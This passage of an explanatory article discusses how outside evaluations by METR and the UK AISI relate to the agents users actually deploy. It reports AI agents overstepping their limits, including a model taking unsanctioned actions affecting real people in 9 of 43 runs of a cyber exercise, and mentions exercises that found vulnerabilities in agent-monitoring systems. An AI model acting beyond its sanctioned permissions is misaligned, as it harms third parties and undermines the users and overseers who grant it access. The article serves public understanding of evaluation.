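The worry about friendliness has less support in METR's published work. METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate while Anthropic still had the right to veto the review. METR also lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, that tested the companies' internal systems for monitoring agents, and both found new vulnerabilities. These examples don't prove that METR would be as blunt if a finding threatened a major release, and the public can't see any criticism METR decided not to make.

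### The tested model and the product

Even a thorough, independent and fully published evaluation describes a particular model in a particular setting, and the user's agent may differ in several ways from what was tested.

An evaluator may test a model without the safeguards that apply to generally available models. AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, as was then standard in its cyber tests. It also says the test ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic applies to generally available models such as Fable 5.

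Nine in 43 is about 21%, but that is not a good estimate for an agent tidying an inbox, because the task was to break into something and the usual protections were off. The result still matters because it showed what the model might attempt if the safeguards failed, and because some of the consequences were real.

The model may change between the test and the release. In a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A result from an early version may not hold after further training.

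The harness also affects how often an agent oversteps. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more often in one harness than in two others. A travel company that builds an agent on the same model will add its own tools and standing instructions. An evaluator who tested the model in a bare sandbox can't know that the company's agent also has the user's passport number and a saved credit card.

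Outside reviews can also fall behind model updates. The August risk report covers February to July 2026, so METR's October review of it didn't assess Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. For reasons like this, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when a model goes on sale. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a trial of that approach. Participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and approved the non-public information it could disclose.

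### What a user can do with the results

The case for outside evaluation is that nobody else can supply the same evidence. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* quotes METR's conclusion that regular independent assessment is "among the most valuable concrete steps" for managing the risk of misaligned agents inside AI companies. Even the review that found Anthropic's evidence inadequate was useful, because without it the public would have had only Anthropic's assurance.

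But these results are hard to apply to an agent working in someone's inbox. To decide whether it may pay invoices, a user needs to know how likely this product, with these tools, is to pay one it shouldn't. Neither "low" catastrophic risk nor the 3.1% figure gives that probability. Cotra also points out that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify cleanly. Until that changes, comparing two companies' system cards won't reliably show whose agent is more trustworthy.

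Users can act on bad results more easily than on good ones. Mythos 5's 39% was reason enough to keep spare passwords away from it, whatever the rate in ordinary use. The 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 is welcome, but it doesn't justify restoring access to those passwords.
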